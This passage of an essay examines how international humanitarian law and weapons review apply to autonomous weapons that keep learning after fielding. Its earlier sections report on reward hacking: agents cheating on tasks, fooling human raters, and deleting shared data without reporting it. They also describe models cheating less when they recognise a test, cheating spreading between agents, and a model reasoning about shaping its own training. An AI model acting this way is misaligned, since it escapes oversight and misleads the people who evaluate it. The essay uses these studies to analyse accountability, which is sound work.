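Schuller supports his claim that a robot with broad discretion will behave as no human would by citing OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by the AI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

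Researchers now call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Unlike the boat, Surrender Bot achieves what its designers said they wanted, but it is more like the boat if the real aim was reconciliation.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies that would all apply to a robot like this one. It could imitate human demonstrations, such as recordings of soldiers who had persuaded others to surrender. People could also rate its behaviour, and Clark and Amodei speculated that very little feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But human raters can be fooled. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a simulated claw that was meant to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which made the person watching think it had succeeded.

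Another remedy was to train an agent on many similar games so that it learned their general purpose. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent used to racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might then treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were higher. Because nobody actually loses a leg in the laboratory, Surrender Bot's training there carries the same danger.

Designers can also penalise a system for moving too far from behaviour they already know. The research talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents a method that uses a reference policy, meaning a known way of behaving, and can provably improve performance on the real goal without measuring that goal directly. It did better than commonly used penalties in five realistic test environments. For Surrender Bot, the reference might be the way trained soldiers clear a building. This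 would leave more room for learning than a fixed list of actions, but a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty, so the method could supplement hard rules but not replace them.

### Instructions in ordinary words

Schuller's claim that AI needs its goals in numbers no longer describes how people give instructions. Language models accept goals in ordinary words, including "do the right thing". Developers still use numbers in training, where they turn human ratings and automatic checks into scores that the model learns to raise. A proxy can therefore distort the model's behaviour even if the user never states one.

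His view that we must assume a system could take any action nobody has forbidden is also too strong. Models trained on human writing learn much of what people take for granted, much as Clark and Amodei hoped an agent might learn common sense from many similar games. People would rarely need to tell a current model not to lobotomize anyone to clear a building. But a model can accept an instruction, and even describe its purpose correctly, without following it.

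Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. This is Schuller's worry in a nonlethal setting, since the agent did what it was asked in a way its users would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

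The best of these rates are low, and the spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws the same conclusion from its hacking tests. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, by going outside the task or breaking an explicit rule, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute names military decision-making as a field where unintended actions could have very serious consequences. These results are a reason to put a weapon's hard rules in software that the model cannot alter, because the model may break a rule that exists only as an instruction.

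If a combat robot behaved better whenever it could tell it was in a laboratory, its laboratory record would be a poor guide to its conduct in battle. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a test designed to tempt models into a shortcut. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the test as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one test.

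Models like these can also pick up habits from what they read, without anyone retraining them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. This complicates Schuller's distinction between frozen and learning systems. If robots shared reports of what had worked, one robot's discovery that screaming brings surrender could spread to the rest, even if engineers had frozen every model before the battle.

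A report from the safety lab Apollo Research, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, raises a different difficulty. Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training. For example, it considers that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future. The model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of seeking reward during training. They warn that a model with bad goals could use similar reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals, and act on them later.

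Neither Gray Swan nor Apollo Research studied weapons, and a robot that aims a laser need not contain a language model. The behaviour Apollo found is also far from that of a machine that gives itself new goals, which Schuller rightly treats as a separate problem. It still matters for his test, which uses behaviour before fielding as evidence of behaviour afterwards. A model that behaved well to avoid being changed would weaken that evidence even if its goals stayed the same. If a weapon kept learning in battle, the problem would continue in the field, because every engagement would also be training.

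## Responsibility and legal review when a weapon changes after fielding

Suppose a navy's lawyers approve a submarine that learns to recognise warships, after tests that justify approval. By the seventh week of its first patrol, its model has changed, and nobody on shore knows how. That week, the submarine misidentifies a passenger ferry as a warship and sinks it.

A criminal court would struggle to convict anyone. Hua explains that international criminal law generally holds combatants responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires prosecutors to prove more, namely that the accused either intended the consequence or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who knew only that the submarine might one day misidentify a ship would not have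 had that awareness.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it and know how it will behave, and that the makers and operators of a learning machine may be able to do neither. He called this problem the "responsibility gap". Hua sees the same difficulty with weapons. She writes that if nobody could foresee that a weapon would fail in a particular way, no human could be held responsible for the harm.

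That may overstate the gap in responsibility. A driver who sets out with worn brakes can foresee a crash without knowing where it will happen. Officers who let a submarine retrain itself on its own guesses might likewise have reason to expect mistakes about civilian ships, even if they could not say which ship or why. The gap exists when the kind of error was unforeseeable, or when the risk people foresaw was too small for a criminal conviction.

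Even if no individual is criminally liable for the ferry, the state may still be responsible. Hua notes that international prosecutors generally reserve their cases for the most serious crimes, so many violations of IHL are never treated as crimes. Additional Protocol I makes states liable to compensate for violations by their armed forces, whether or not a court convicts an individual. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation.

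### Schuller's answer

Schuller places the fault much earlier than the sinking. In his Just Security post, he argues that people who create a weapon they cannot predict have already failed in their legal duty, whatever the weapon later does. By that standard, an officer who pleaded that nobody could predict the submarine's behavior would be admitting that it should never have left port. Schuller rejects any lower standard because it would let operators blame the computer.

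This works well against careless fielding, but it is less clear which humans bear the duty. The engineers, the lawyer who reviewed the submarine, the officials who approved it and the commander who launched it each supply part of the prediction. If each relied reasonably on the others, the prediction could be bad without any of them being personally at fault. Even if someone did breach the duty, the breach is not automatically a crime.

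The ferry case is harder because the navy had good grounds for its prediction. Schuller's test requires only reasonable predictability, so a weapon can pass it and still kill civilians by mistake. Nobody seems to have done wrong on his approach, just as nobody may have done wrong when a well-made shell has a faulty fuse. One can accept this, since armies have always used weapons that sometimes fail, but it leaves open what the state owes the passengers' families.

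The navy knows more after the sinking, so sending out another submarine of the same type is a new decision that needs a new prediction. If investigators cannot find out why the submarine attacked the ferry, which Schuller accepts can happen with AI, they will have trouble showing that the next one won't do the same. Schuller does not say so, but his test implies that the navy should then keep the other submarines in port, or at least stop them learning, until it finds new grounds for confidence.

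An investigation would also need the model as it was when the submarine fired the torpedo. A submarine that overwrites its model each time it learns destroys that evidence, so its designers should make it save every version.

### What Hua would add

Hua thinks Schuller offers the best available starting point because he asks whether humans can predict compliance rather than whether a human can intervene. But she finds that his 2017 article offers "scant practical guidance" on how to build a weapon that passes this test. His 2019 article gives designers something more definite, using the example of a submarine hunter with a cutoff and hard rules, but he doesn't specify how much testing is enough or when learning should stop.

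Hua also objects that Schuller considers how a weapon might behave unpredictably on a complex battlefield but neglects how it interacts with its operator. When a human and a machine share control, compliance depends on both. People may trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, and Hua expects sophisticated, opaque software to make this worse. Operators may also intervene because a sound choice looks strange to them. She therefore proposes having different operators train with the weapon in each test scenario.

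The criticism barely applies to a submarine that has no contact with anyone, but it matters a good deal for supervised weapons, especially if they keep learning after fielding. An operator learns from experience when to trust a system. If the system then changes, that experience may mislead the operator, who may go on trusting it in situations where it has become worse. Testing operators once, with the original model, would not catch this.

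Hua also adds a higher standard, "(feasible) optimal predictability, but at least reasonable predictability". She bases it on military necessity, which she reads as forbidding harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy, and on rules that require attackers to limit the danger to civilians. Under one of these rules, an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

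Hua anticipates the objection that the law requires only feasible precautions. Soldiers under fire cannot search for the best possible option, but software may be able to. Designers can have it weigh the possible results of each action by their likelihood and importance, then choose the action with the best total. Hua thinks this would add a negligible burden once a weapon meets the reasonable standard.

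That seems optimistic, because someone has to put civilian harm and military advantage into the calculation, and Surrender Bot showed how a score can leave out what matters. A weapon that only maximised its chance of complying with the law would never fire. Hua's duty therefore makes most sense as a choice between actions of similar military value, which is how the treaty rule on choosing targets works.

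The best average performance can also conflict with predictability. Suppose a frozen model wrongly attacks 1% of the non-targets it meets in every trial, while a version that keeps learning averages 0.5% but reaches 5% in a few trials. "Optimal predictability" could favour either version, so a navy would have to decide how much weight to give the bad trials.

### Approving attacks and overriding them

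Hua writes that Roff and Moyes want a human legal judgment before each attack because they worry that people who set only the broader plan would know too little about the time and place of each attack to predict its outcome. Schuller has a similar concern, but they disagree with him about whether a prediction made weeks earlier can be good enough.

Their rule would have identified someone who approved the attack on the ferry, which would help a court, but it might not have saved the ferry. If the screen showed a warship with 99% certainty and the officer had no other information, the officer would have exercised very little judgment in approving the attack.

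The legal scholar Peter Margulies proposes "dynamic diligence", a position between theirs and Schuller's. As Hua describes it, the weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as cities, and humans must be able to override it at any time, though they need not intervene if the machine could do the job as well or better. Margulies also accepts that prior approval may not be feasible when a weapon has to react faster than people can. The difficulty Sparrow and Lucas raised about submarines applies here too, because the weapon has to recognise which settings are risky.

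Margulies first devised the standard as a form of superior responsibility, under which commanders answer for their subordinates, and treated the weapon as the subordinate. This approach could also narrow the responsibility gap, because a commander could be at fault for failing to supervise the submarine without having foreseen its particular mistake. But commanders ordinarily answer for crimes that subordinates commit, and on Schuller's account a machine cannot commit a crime because it makes no decisions. The law would probably have to make poor supervision of a weapon an offence in its own right.

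Hua thinks even the possibility of an override can do harm. In her example, a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians. A human supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which looks more lawful because the situation resembles a familiar one. Some of the facts are different, though, and Y turns out worse. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require insulating the weapon from human control. (As printed, her example has Y causing fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right. The argument needs more than ten, and that is presumably what she meant.)

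The example works because Hua tells the reader how many people each strike will kill. The supervisor has only the machine's estimate and his own, and has to decide which to believe. Suppose the machine expects 15 deaths at Y and he expects five. If each is equally likely to be right, striking Y would kill ten people on average, the same as striking X. Overriding is worse only if the machine is more likely to be right when the two disagree, and somebody would have to establish that before removing the override.

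Even when a machine usually chooses better than people do, a supervisor who sometimes overrides it can reduce mistakes. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 choices between two targets and gets 50 wrong, while a supervisor making every choice alone would get 100 wrong. If he overrides the machine only 20 times, when he has strong evidence against its choice, and is right 15 times, the total number of mistakes falls from 50 to 40. If he is right only five times, it rises to 60.

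An override can therefore help even when the human is the worse judge overall, but it can also hurt. Margulies calls the value of human input "an empirical question", and the arithmetic supports him. For a weapon that learns after fielding, the answer may change during use. Trials might show that supervisors of the original model did more harm than good. If the navy removed the override for that reason and the model later deteriorated, the override would be missing when it was most useful. Hua's example is a good reason to test overrides before requiring them everywhere, but it does not justify removing one from a weapon whose later versions nobody has tested.

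### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any "new weapon", but with software it can be hard to say when a weapon is new. A submarine's machine-learning model may change during a deployment even though nobody has replaced any parts.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, says that states must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. For a learning weapon, this means a new review whenever learning changes how it selects or engages targets. That would include learning to recognise ships but usually not learning to run the engine more quietly, so the ICRC and Schuller roughly agree on which changes require a new review.

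Taken literally, this could require a review after every update to the submarine's recognition model. The submarine could not get one without breaking its silence. The navy would have to stop the learning, bring the submarine back into contact, or find a way for reviewers to approve changes in advance.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the department reviews the legality of its weapons. The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding, unless an exception applies.

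A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so "substantially" from the approved version that it falls outside what the officials approved. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, environment or targets, or in the countermeasures expected from the enemy. The military departments must also test "any changes to the system" after initial operational testing. On a natural reading, this includes changes that a system makes to itself through machine learning. The departments must also monitor whether changes in the design or the surroundings call for more tests. A submarine that moved into busier waters might need new tests even if its software stayed the same.

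The approval process fits changes that engineers make, because they can finish a new version, test it and wait for permission to field it. A submarine that revises its model on patrol is already in the field, so no official can approve the revision before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming objects are exempt from the senior approvals, though not from testing. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would apparently not cover Schuller's learning land mine.

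The department also wants more insight into the machine than Schuller does. Its directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to explain the technologies and data sources, in as much depth as the possible consequences of a wrong attack warrant. Human Rights Watch (2023) nonetheless called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons, and described it as a revision of the 2012 policy rather than a radical change.

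The 2023 text appears to still be current as of early December 2026, though people have been pressing for changes. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step towards legislation, but a panel's approval does not itself change the law or the directive.

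Reviewers could reconcile review with learning by approving a range of behaviour instead of a single model. The directive's reference to the scope of an earlier approval leaves some room for this. Reviewers could make the on-board check suggested earlier a condition of approval, and let the submarine keep learning as long as its false-alarm rate on the stored recordings stayed below 0.1%.

Showing that a model meets such a limit takes a lot of data. If a model makes no false alarms on *n* independent non-target contacts, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 contacts without a false alarm. A submarine that met 100 such contacts a week would need 30 weeks to gather fresh evidence for one version of its model, and by then it would be using another version. Testing on stored recordings avoids the delay,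 but the recordings come only from waters that were already known.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC shares several of Schuller's premises. It holds that a human always makes the decision to launch, and it asks users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It also treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It therefore concludes that commanders, when they activate the weapon, must assess every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its use, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes in the meantime. For a learning submarine, those changes would have to include changes to its own model.

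Schuller and the ICRC disagree about weapons that learn. Schuller would judge each combination of authorities and capabilities on its facts. The ICRC thinks weapons whose functioning can change after activation are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do. Part of its reasoning is that people could forecast the behaviour of such complex systems only in probabilities. That can't be decisive, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. The stronger reason is that a learning weapon's error rate may change from week to week, while a gun's scatter stays much the same.

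The ICRC would forbid a weapon that its users could not sufficiently explain, even if an excellent record in realistic trials allowed it to pass Schuller's test. Schuller's position is stronger when the trials resemble the war. When they don't, knowing why a model succeeded helps people judge whether it will succeed again, so a reasonable prediction may depend partly on explanation.

The ICRC also sees a larger role for human intervention under existing law than Schuller does. Attackers who learn that a target is not military must cancel or suspend the attack if feasible. The duty to take precautions may also require them to use a feasible alternative weapon if it would let a human intervene and reduce civilian harm. Schuller may be right that IHL has no general rule requiring human input close to the attack, but the law may still require it in particular cases.

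The ICRC also wants a new treaty, and in 2023 its president joined the UN secretary-general in calling on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. Its proposed rules would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long these weapons operate, over what area, and how many attacks they make. It would also require human supervision as far as feasible, or else a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon.

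Surrender Bot would be illegal under these rules whatever it learned. The submarine hunter would fare better under the rules on targets, and the ICRC observes that a merchant ship is less likely to trigger a weapon that looks for the signature of an enemy submarine. But its learning, long patrols and silence would all count against it. Schuller's test treats such limits as ways of making a weapon predictable, not as fixed requirements, so a navy could drop one if the others made the weapon predictable enough.

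The ICRC also draws a different lesson from mines than Schuller does. It recalls that states restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and that in 1997 most of them decided the restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines are still lawful, so Schuller's point about delay holds. But the states that signed the ban had stopped trusting armies to judge each use of an anti-personnel mine, and they might also stop trusting them to judge each use of a weapon that learns.
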